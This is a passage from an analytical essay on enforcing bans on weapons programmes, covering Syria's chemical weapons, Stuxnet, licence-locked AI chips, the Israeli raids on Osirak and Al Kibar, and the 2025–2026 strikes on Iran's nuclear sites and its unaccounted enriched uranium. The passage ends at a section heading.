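But the removal covered only what Syria had declared. Within months, reports emerged of helicopters dropping barrels of chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria could legally keep but not use as a weapon. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. The sarin's chemistry matched an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, which suggests that Assad had kept some of it, or at least the means to make more.

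The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which the attack had come. Syrian aircraft were using it again within about a day. A year later, on 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, according to the OPCW. The United States, Britain and France responded by firing 105 missiles at three sites they linked to the chemical programme.

Chemical attacks continued after the first strike. The second may have helped, because large attacks became rare after it, though the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in May 2019. By then Assad had won back most of the country and had less need of such weapons. Both strikes punished the use of chemical weapons but did not give anyone control of those that remained. The OPCW's inspectors could find gaps in Syria's declaration but could not search the whole country.

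### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a computer worm that attacked the centrifuge plant at Natanz in Iran, one of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. Most analysts believe the same two governments wrote the worm, though neither has officially admitted it.

The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a removable drive. The worm searched for particular devices that set the speed of electric motors. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is designed to spin 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet made the devices raise this to 1,410 for 15 minutes, which would put about 75% more stress on the rotor and bring it close to its breaking point. About 27 days later it slowed the motors for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it sped them up again. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

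*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates the damage from the IAEA's inspection reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Ordinary breakage could destroy up to 10% of the machines a year, so Stuxnet may have done about a year's worth of normal damage in a few months. The researchers could not prove that the worm caused the damage, because nobody outside Iran knew which speed-control devices the plant used.

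Estimates of the delay vary widely. Some American officials put it at 18 months to two years. Yet Albright and colleagues found that the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were failing. If 1,000 of the 8,692 centrifuges had stood idle for a whole year while the others ran, the plant would have lost about six weeks of production. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

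A growing stock does not rule out a delay, since it might have grown faster without the worm. Albright and colleagues point out that the plant was running well below its design capacity and had begun to need more raw material for the same output. But Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of damage inconclusive and thinks the attack may even have helped Tehran. Iran took more care to protect its plants afterwards, and foreign governments relaxed because they thought the programme was in trouble. The two-year estimate seems hard to reconcile with the production figures, unless it includes disruption the inspectors could not see.

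In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay uses Stuxnet to dispute the idea that hacking lets weak countries threaten strong ones. Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of a secret plant and used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. The New York Times reported that its makers tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. Few countries could do all this, and in Lindsay's view the result was "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". He concludes that cyber attacks add a little to the power of states that are already strong, and appeal to them mainly when fear of a wider war rules out more violent action.

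A temporary slow-down can still help an enforcer. Sabotage lengthens the breakout time, and if the sabotage is secret, the violator may waste months blaming its own engineers. But the attacker cannot easily tell how much damage it has done, and the method becomes much less effective once the victim understands it. Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers, some 40% of them outside Iran, and anyone could study the code. An enforcer sabotaging AI training would face similar problems.

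### Chips that need a licence

Sabotage relies on a weakness the owner does not know about. Manufacturers could instead openly build a shutoff into their machines. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it reached Chechnya but would not start because the dealer had locked it remotely.

An AI chip could work on a similar principle but would not need an order to stop. Its maker would build in a counter and a public key, a number the chip uses to check digital signatures. A licensing body would hold the matching private key, without which no one can produce a valid signature. Each signed licence would let the chip perform a certain number of calculations. When the counter reached zero, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner supplied a new licence.

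The enforcer could then stop a violator by doing nothing, without having to reach the data centre. The owner would have to persuade the licensing body to keep the chips running, so delay and disagreement would hurt the violator instead of helping it.

The size of each licence determines how much of a training run a cluster can complete before renewing. At the working speed used earlier, 10,000 chips need about three days for a run of 10^24 calculations. If every licence covered 10^19 calculations, each chip would have to renew after about seven hours, when the cluster had completed only a tenth of the run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete the whole run on one round of licences. Smaller licences give tighter control, but then a broken connection or a fault at the licensing body could stop computing at hospitals and banks within hours.

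*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a state with good laboratories. It discusses chips that report their own location, which a violator could fake by extracting the chip's secret key. With a licensed chip, an attacker could also try to reset the counter or bypass the check. One proposed defence is a sealed case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. If a violator has to open each case separately, unlocking 10,000 chips takes 10,000 difficult operations. A flaw in the software that all the chips share would be much worse, because finding it once could be enough to unlock them all.

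Millions of AI chips already in use have no such mechanism. Owners will eventually replace them, but more efficient training methods keep old chips dangerous for longer. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and controls what it may do. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing. Somebody would still have to find the chips and make their owners accept the device.

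Some of the technology already exists. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a licence. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can report where its chips are, though customers choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that American companies export, but it would only require officials to study stronger controls. As of late 2026, no international body exists to license AI chips.

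Establishing trust in whoever holds the key may be harder than the engineering. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it was selling in China contained a remote shut-off. Nvidia denied that they did and argued that such switches would help hackers. A thief who copied the private key could license any chip in the world, and the body holding the key could shut down a country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute.

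The United States and China could share the power to sign chip licences. If every licence needed both signatures, either government could stop the other's chips whenever relations soured. If one signature were enough, each could license its own violations. They could add a third signatory and require any two of the three, but that third party would settle every dispute between them, and both would have strong reasons to bribe, threaten or hack it.

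## Bombing a single exposed reactor: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

An enforcer that cannot inspect a forbidden plant or shut it down may decide to bomb it. The easiest target is a single building above ground, in a known place, that has not started operating. Israel bombed two such reactors, one outside Baghdad in 1981 and one at Al Kibar in eastern Syria in 2007, and destroyed both without losing a pilot. People still disagree about how much the raids did to keep either country from getting nuclear weapons.

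Reactors provide a route to a bomb that needs no enrichment plant. When U-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons, some of it turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel in a process called reprocessing. Fuel becomes intensely radioactive in a running reactor, so an attacker has a strong reason to strike before the reactor starts.

### Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a gas-graphite reactor from France, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a less suitable research reactor (Reiter 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and the IAEA was to inspect the reactor. But Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production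 of an Arab atomic weapon".

Before bombing Iraq's reactor, Israel asked France and Italy to stop helping Iraq, according to Air Force Magazine (2012), and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French factory, damaging the reactor cores before delivery. Iranian jets bombed the reactor site in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by F-15s, destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

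Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The resolution condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It called on Israel not to repeat such an attack and to open its own nuclear plants to the IAEA, but imposed no sanctions. Israel paid no compensation and still keeps the IAEA out of its main reactor, at Dimona. Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, thinks the main lesson may be that such condemnation has little long-term effect, since the raid gradually became respectable.

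### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Supporters say the raid kept Iraq from having nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed Iraq's pursuit of them by up to 15 years. Reiter considers the analyst Jeremy Tamsett's version of this case the most careful. Tamsett argued in 2004 that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. Enrichment was harder, and Iraq never got it working well enough to make a bomb.

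His argument depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The table lists estimates that Reiter collected and adds how long the reactor would have taken, under each estimate, to make 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | four months |
| Israel | 8 kg | one year |
| France | 4 kg | two years |
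| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | four years |
| CIA | 1 kg | eight years |

The CIA thought that surrounding the core with extra uranium could raise the output to 10 kg, but that Iraq would struggle to do this without the French or the IAEA noticing. Reiter emphasizes that difficulty. French technicians were always at the site. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. The reactor would also have burned more fuel than research could explain, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

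Critics, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, replied that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it did for some months after the Iranian raid, or black out the cameras on the pretext of an air-raid alert. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

He also thinks the raid made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers come partly from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom the defector Hussein Kamel called a "professional liar". +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes the American journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people.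 The programme clearly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected these to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and three more each year from 1997.

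Braut-Hegghammer goes further than Reiter. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, she concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, though it also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path. Her policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience for a later, uninspected reactor, rather than to make plutonium for a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, believes that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, but his source is Hamza.

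As a rough comparison, suppose Osirak had started up at the beginning of 1982 and Iraq had secretly diverted plutonium at the CIA's figure of 1 kg a year. Iraq would have had 8 kg by 1990, three or four years before Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium. At Israel's figure, it would have had 8 kg by 1983, so the raid would have gained a decade. But if inspectors or the French would have stopped the diversion, the raid gained no time on the plutonium route and brought the secret enrichment programme forward. In either case, Iraq also had to design a working weapon, which Reiter notes its scientists had not finished by 1991.

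Reiter's confidence in the inspectors seems justified for a slow diversion with French staff watching, but it is less convincing for a crisis. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and turn it into a bomb, as Reiter mentions in a note. Cameras will not deter a government that no longer cares about being caught, and a supplier can only withhold fuel it has not yet delivered. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a secret programme a few years later without the raid. The evidence therefore supports Braut-Hegghammer's verdict of mixed effects better than it supports either Barak's claim of 15 years or the opposite claim that the raid only helped Saddam.

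The raid clearly made Iraq's nuclear work harder for outsiders to see. Before it, foreigners worked every day at the centre of the programme. Afterwards, Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin, while its scientists enriched uranium elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught them to disguise and disperse the buildings. Few people abroad understood the size of the programme until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 war.

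### Al Kibar

Syria kept its reactor secret from the start. The building stood near the Euphrates without visible air defences, and a false roof and walls hid the reactor's outline. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite photographs but could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside it. According to press accounts, Israeli agents had copied them from the computer of Syria's top nuclear official while he was in Vienna. The photographs showed a gas-graphite reactor very similar to the one North Korea had used to make plutonium for its bombs, and one showed a North Korean nuclear official with his Syrian counterpart.

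Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. The CIA was very sure that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no reprocessing plant. Four years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the mission would be easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a stated justification would cause "severe blowback". He offered instead to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it.

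Olmert expected Syria to stall until the reactor was running, after which bombing it might spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Syria was also a hostile neighbour of Israel, while the United States was thousands of miles away. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5–6 September 2007.

Syria did not retaliate in 2007, as Israel had planned. In 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin had announced the Osirak raid, although military intelligence wanted to blame Iran, according to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*. In 2007 Israel said nothing, and it did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Israeli officials reasoned that if nobody boasted, President Assad could pretend that little had happened. Assad would have had to admit to a secret reactor to justify a counter-attack, so he said that Israel had hit an unused military building. Syria's army was also much weaker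 than Israel's.

This silence probably reduced the danger of war, but it also left Israel's evidence unexamined. The United States published some of the photographs only in April 2008. By then Syria had bulldozed the site and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors made a single visit in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025 the agency reported finding uranium particles at another site that it suspected was connected to the reactor.

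The case for this raid is stronger than the case for the Osirak raid. Al Kibar had no inspectors to lose, and its reactor was of a type well suited to making plutonium. Syria depended on North Korea for the technology, and nobody has shown that it tried to rebuild. Without the raid, Islamic State fighters, who held the area from 2014 to 2017, might have captured a working reactor. However, Syria had no known reprocessing plant, so it may have been years from a bomb, which would have left time for the diplomacy Bush proposed. Civil war broke out in 2011, and its effect on Syria's nuclear plans cannot be separated from that of the bombing.

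### Sixteen attacks on nuclear plants

Two raids are too few to support a general rule, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009, revised 2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear plants or seriously considered it. Including attacks that were considered but not carried out matters because there have been so many. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking an enrichment plant in South Africa. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a strike on one in Pakistan and then called it off.

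A government was more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider it, if the two had already fought, if the other country was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies were very different. All three conditions applied to Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria. The prospect of retaliation or condemnation made little difference in the statistical analysis.

That last result is hard to reconcile with individual decisions. India held back partly because its officials expected condemnation, as Fuhrmann himself reports, and Bush gave a similar reason in 2007. The discrepancy may be because the study groups serious plans with actual attacks. The prospect of retaliation might stop a government from carrying out a plan but not from making one.

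In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether each of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks did worse because the bombers missed or did not know where the important plants were. There were so few peacetime raids that the average depends heavily on how one judges Osirak. Iraq and Syria also each had one main plant, so their cases are a poor guide to a country with several.

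Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb. The legal case for attacking is weakest at that stage, because no armed attack is imminent. An enforcer that waits for a stronger legal case will therefore probably face more plants to hit and engineers who know how to rebuild them.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief that a target's reaction also depends on how close it is to a bomb. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may find nobody willing to sell it a second reactor. One that can already make its own bomb material can recover quickly, and a raid may persuade its leaders to finish the weapon. She offers this as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

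### Why one strike leads to another

Suppose each strike sets a programme back by five years and the government keeps trying to build a bomb. An enforcer that wants to prevent a bomb for 20 years then has to strike four times, at the start and after 5, 10 and 15 years. In general, it needs H/d strikes, rounded up, where H is the number of years it wants to prevent a bomb and d is the delay in years from each strike.

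Each later strike also requires finding the new plant. If the enforcer has an 80% chance of finding and destroying it each time, the chance that all three later strikes succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. That estimate is too high if the first raid drives the work into hiding. An article at History News Network describes the Osirak strike as a one-time benefit for Israel, because later targets would be dispersed or hardened and intelligence about them would be poorer.

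The delay may shrink too, since bombs do not destroy what engineers have learned.

| Delay from each strike | Strikes needed for 20 years | Chance that all the later ones succeed |
|---|---|---|
| always 5 years | 4 | 51% |
| 5 years at first, then 20% shorter each time | 8 | 21% |
| 5 years at first, then half as long each time | no number is enough | – |

In the last row the delays add up to less than ten years, however often the enforcer strikes.

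A more determined government can shorten d by hiring more scientists, as Saddam did. If the enforcer also loses sight of the work, it may not know when to strike again. Estimating the delay from photographs of the rubble therefore leaves out much of what determines whether a raid succeeded. Interviews with the target's scientists would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely get them until years later.

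The sequence can end early if something else removes the danger. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to accept inspectors, and Syria fell into civil war, but Israel could not have counted on either when it attacked. If there is a 5% chance each year of such an event, an enforcer that gains five years per strike will need more than four strikes on average, and one that gains ten years will need about two and a half. The enforcer can try to improve those odds by offering the other government a settlement, though Braut-Hegghammer concedes that bombing may leave less room to negotiate one.

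## Bombing buried and dispersed sites: Iran since 2025

At Osirak and Al Kibar, bombing one building destroyed most of what mattered. Iran spread its enrichment work over several sites and put the most valuable parts underground. Its enriched uranium could also be moved by truck.

Centrifuges work on uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated. In that form, Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% uranium weighs about 650 kg and, packed together, would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Nobody would store it that way, because so much in one place could start a chain reaction. Small separate cylinders are safer, and they are easy to move and hide.

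Partly destroying a stock of uranium also achieves less than partly destroying an enrichment plant. Breaking half of a plant's centrifuges doubles the time the plant needs for each bomb, but destroying half of a stock big enough for ten bombs still leaves enough for five. A raid would have to destroy more than 90% of Iran's stock to leave less than one bomb's worth.

### Natanz, Fordow and the Isfahan tunnels

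Iran had three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025. Two were at Natanz, south of Tehran. One of these was a pilot plant above ground, and the other was much larger and buried under concrete and earth. The third plant was at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had been building it in secret until the American, British and French governments exposed it in 2009. Its halls are 80 to 90 metres underground, according to published estimates.

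Isfahan, further south, had factories that converted uranium from one chemical form to another, including the metal used in bombs. Iran also stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a network of tunnels there, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

Israel could bomb Natanz with its own aircraft, but it had nothing that analysts expected to reach Fordow. The only conventional weapon they thought might reach it was the American Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bomb of about 13.6 tonnes. Its published reach is about 60 metres, less than the depth of Fordow, so even this bomb might have failed. Only the B-2 bomber carries it in service, and only the United States has B-2s. Israel had acted alone against Iraq and Syria, but it needed the United States to join in against Fordow. Any prohibition that relies on this bomb gives the United States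 something close to a veto over enforcement.

Even US bombs may not reach the Isfahan tunnels. CNN reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators the military had not used its largest bunker-buster bomb there because the site was too deep for the bomb to be effective. The United States could therefore threaten the centrifuges at Fordow, but probably not the uranium at Isfahan.

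### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. More than 200 aircraft took part in the first wave, compared with the eight F-16s that bombed Osirak. The Israeli military counted around 900 targets hit in some 1,500 sorties during the campaign, which it called Rising Lion. Most of the targets were unrelated to uranium. Israel first had to suppress Iran's air defences and missile launchers, and it also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

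The American part, called Midnight Hammer, came on 22 June and lasted about 25 minutes. More than 125 aircraft took part, but only seven were B-2s. The B-2s dropped twelve of the big bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

The 25-minute strike took a long time to prepare. According to Caine, one American defence agency had been studying Fordow since 2009, and its work helped to shape the bomb. Israel had also spent nine days clearing Iranian air defences from the B-2s' path. An enforcer that discovered a new buried site with a few months of breakout time left could not count on either advantage.

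### What the first assessments measured

President Trump announced within hours that the plants had been "obliterated". Over the next ten days, estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years. They came from the CIA, the IAEA, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spokesman, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank led by the former inspector David Albright.

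| Source of the estimate | Date in 2025 | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA (leaked) | 24 June | a delay of months | the military's first damage reports, with low confidence |
| Albright's institute | 24 June | enrichment programme effectively destroyed, but uranium and spare centrifuges remain | mainly commercial satellite pictures |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | a delay of many years | unpublished intelligence |
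| CIA | 25 June | key sites destroyed, years to rebuild | new intelligence from a source it called reliable |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | 29 June | some enrichment possible again within months | past inspections and satellite pictures |
| Pentagon | 2 July | a delay of one to two years | unpublished intelligence |

Nobody listed in the table had been inside the halls since the attack, and satellites can photograph craters but not centrifuges under 80 metres of rock. Grossi thought the centrifuges at Fordow were no longer working because centrifuges spin so fast that a violent shock or a sudden loss of power can wreck them even if the roof holds.

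The estimates disagree partly because they measured different things. The CIA was talking about rebuilding the plants Iran had lost, while Grossi meant getting a few groups of centrifuges running somewhere, which needs far less, so they could both be right. The Israeli commission said the delay would last only if Iran did not get hold of nuclear material. This was a major caveat, because Iran already had nuclear material and nobody could show that the bombs had destroyed it.

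More than a year later, the damage to the plants looks severe. The Straits Times' *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters summary from October 2026, reports that the above-ground plant at Natanz was destroyed and the other two were at least badly damaged and are widely believed to be out of action. Even Israel does not allege that Iran is enriching uranium now. In October Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

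This is evidence against the prediction that Iran would be enriching again by the end of 2025. But it doesn't show how long a restart would take, because Iran apparently has not attempted one at those sites. Iran may be unable to restart, it may be waiting, or its leaders may fear that any visible repair would provoke more strikes. If fear is the reason, the strikes are working partly as a deterrent, and Iran could attempt a restart once its leaders no longer fear being bombed again.

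### Where the uranium went

The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from what Iran told them and how the plants had been running. Iran also had about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium in hexafluoride form, including 184 kg enriched to up to 20%. The Business Times notes that the whereabouts of this material are unknown too. The lower grades need more enrichment to reach weapons grade, though most of that work has also been done for the 20% material.

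The best clue to the location of the 60% material is a satellite image of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into an Isfahan tunnel on 9 June 2025, four days before the first bombs fell. CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), a Vietnamese article drawing on the Associated Press, reports that the IAEA suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that a bit more than 200 kg was probably still in the tunnels, with some more at Natanz. He called this a best estimate because his inspectors could not check whether the material was there or whether their seals were intact.

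If he is right, the tunnels alone hold enough for almost five bombs. Up to 240 kg is elsewhere, and the bombing may have destroyed part of it. American intelligence believes Iran can still reach the Isfahan store, according to ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026). In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance. The vehicles may have been removing uranium, clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance, and the pictures cannot show which. On 9 March Grossi said there was no sign that the material had been moved.

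### Continuity of knowledge

When inspectors first examine a stock of uranium, they weigh the containers and take samples. They then seal the containers and often train cameras on them. On later visits they can vouch for the contents without opening the containers by checking the seals and recordings, because nobody could have taken anything out without leaving a trace. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

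Inspectors cannot keep a continuous record of nuclear material if they stay away too long. At the end of July 2025, the agency told Iran that its monthly check of the highly enriched uranium was already overdue. By late November 2026, the check was about sixteen months late. Inspectors who returned now would have to measure everything again, and the measurements would show only what was there that day. They would have to reconstruct what happened in their absence from Iran's records and the rubble.

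Accounting for Iran's 60% enriched uranium would be difficult even if Iran were honest. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of it contains enough U-235 for one bomb. That is less than a tenth of the 441 kg stock, so inspectors would have to account for over 90% of the stock before they could rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. Suppose Iran presented 300 kg and said the bombing had destroyed the other 141 kg. Traces in the ruins could confirm that some cylinders had burst, but probably not how many. Inspectors might then be unable to tell whether the missing uranium, enough for three bombs, had been destroyed or hidden.

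The agency's knowledge also had gaps before the bombing. Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and test centrifuges since February 2021, so they did not know in June 2025 how many spare machines it had. They had good knowledge of the uranium and the declared plants, but not of the equipment Iran could use to set up a plant elsewhere.

### The fourth plant

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it at once, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to go the next day. The Israeli attack on the morning of 13 June prevented the visit, and no inspector has seen the plant.

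Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. Iran International reported in September 2025 that Albright's institute took the IAEA to mean a different site, belonging to a company that makes reactor fuel. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but gave no details. On 13 November the IAEA, which had become "increasingly concerned", reported that it still did not know the plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material" (quoted in Cyprus Mail, 2026).

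The plant may be an empty hall. Governments often declare a plant long before they install anything in it, and Iran announced this one just as the Board was condemning the country, which suggests that the announcement was partly a protest. But if the hall contains centrifuges and is in the same tunnels as the uranium, Iran could enrich the uranium without moving anything outside, where satellites could see it. A plant with a tenth of the capacity of the small one described earlier would need about 80 days to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

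### What the 2026 strikes added

Inspections resumed at some Iranian sites after the bombing of June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, but in September it signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on how to resume. Inspectors gradually returned to 12 of the 13 declared facilities that had not been attacked. The thirteenth was under construction and held no uranium. Iran barred them from every site that had been attacked, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement in November after the Board demanded more information.

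American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Technical talks were due the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much wider war. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

The visible effects on Iran's nuclear programme have been modest. Using satellite pictures, the IAEA found damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water factory at Khondab. Heavy water is used in some reactors that are good at making plutonium, so the damage at Khondab affects a different route to a bomb from the damage at Natanz. At Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, the agency saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. After three months of war, the agency had made no major change to its overall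 assessment of the nuclear programme, according to Shafaq News.

The war, however, ended most of the access the inspectors had regained. Since then they have been able to visit only Bushehr, whose fuel comes from Russia and is far below bomb grade. They can no longer visit, for example, a research reactor in Tehran that runs on uranium enriched to 20%.

A diplomatic agreement briefly came closer than the bombing had to dealing with Iran's enriched uranium. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report, describes a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June 2026. It included a plan to dilute the uranium inside Iran under IAEA monitoring. Dilution reverses enrichment by mixing the material with natural or depleted uranium, and could have added months to the breakout time.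 But Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and Iran said on 19 July that it was taking countermeasures because the Americans had stopped carrying out their side.

### Seizing the uranium

During the war, people in Washington discussed sending ground troops to seize Iran's uranium, because bombs might not reach it and Iran would not hand it over. Seizing it would be physical denial in the strictest sense. It would also be the only military option that let the enforcer know what it had achieved, because soldiers could count and weigh the cylinders they removed.

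There is a precedent for removing the uranium, but not for doing it by force. In 1994 an American team of some 30 people took about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a factory in Kazakhstan. The government had invited them and the material was in a warehouse, but packing it still took about a month. At Isfahan the troops would first have to fight their way to a site hundreds of kilometres inland, hold it against the Iranian army, and dig into tunnels that may have collapsed or contain traps. Uranium hexafluoride also reacts with moist air to form a highly toxic gas, so one broken cylinder could stop the work. A smaller team could work faster, but a force that had to stay for even a week would need thousands of soldiers to protect it.

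Even if the troops found the 200 kg that Grossi expects at Isfahan, the operation could still fail overall, because the other 240 kg would remain unaccounted for. Removing about half the known stock is a poor result for a battle, unless the enforcer has good evidence about the rest.

In November 2026 the IAEA was still asking Iran for an account of the whole stock. The US State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, The Business Times reports. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested it might tempt inspectors to spy.

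### The dispute over access

At the IAEA Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's repeated statements that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from entering the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). A few days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. The heaviest fighting had wound down in April, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire that week.

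Iran's legal case for suspending inspections is weak, because the inspection agreement has no clause that lets a government suspend it when threatened. Grossi has told Iran this several times. Iran's practical worry that inspections could help its attackers is harder to dismiss. Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding of June 2025, and the second war began the day after the IAEA circulated its report of 27 February 2026. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for bombing. There is no evidence that the IAEA meant to help anyone choose targets, but an inspector who established exactly where the uranium was would produce information that an attacker badly wants.

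For an enforcer, whether the loss of inspections was predictable matters more than who is to blame for it. Iraq also became harder to monitor after Osirak. A government that bombs inspected sites should expect to lose the inspections and weigh that loss when deciding whether to attack.

### More time, less warning

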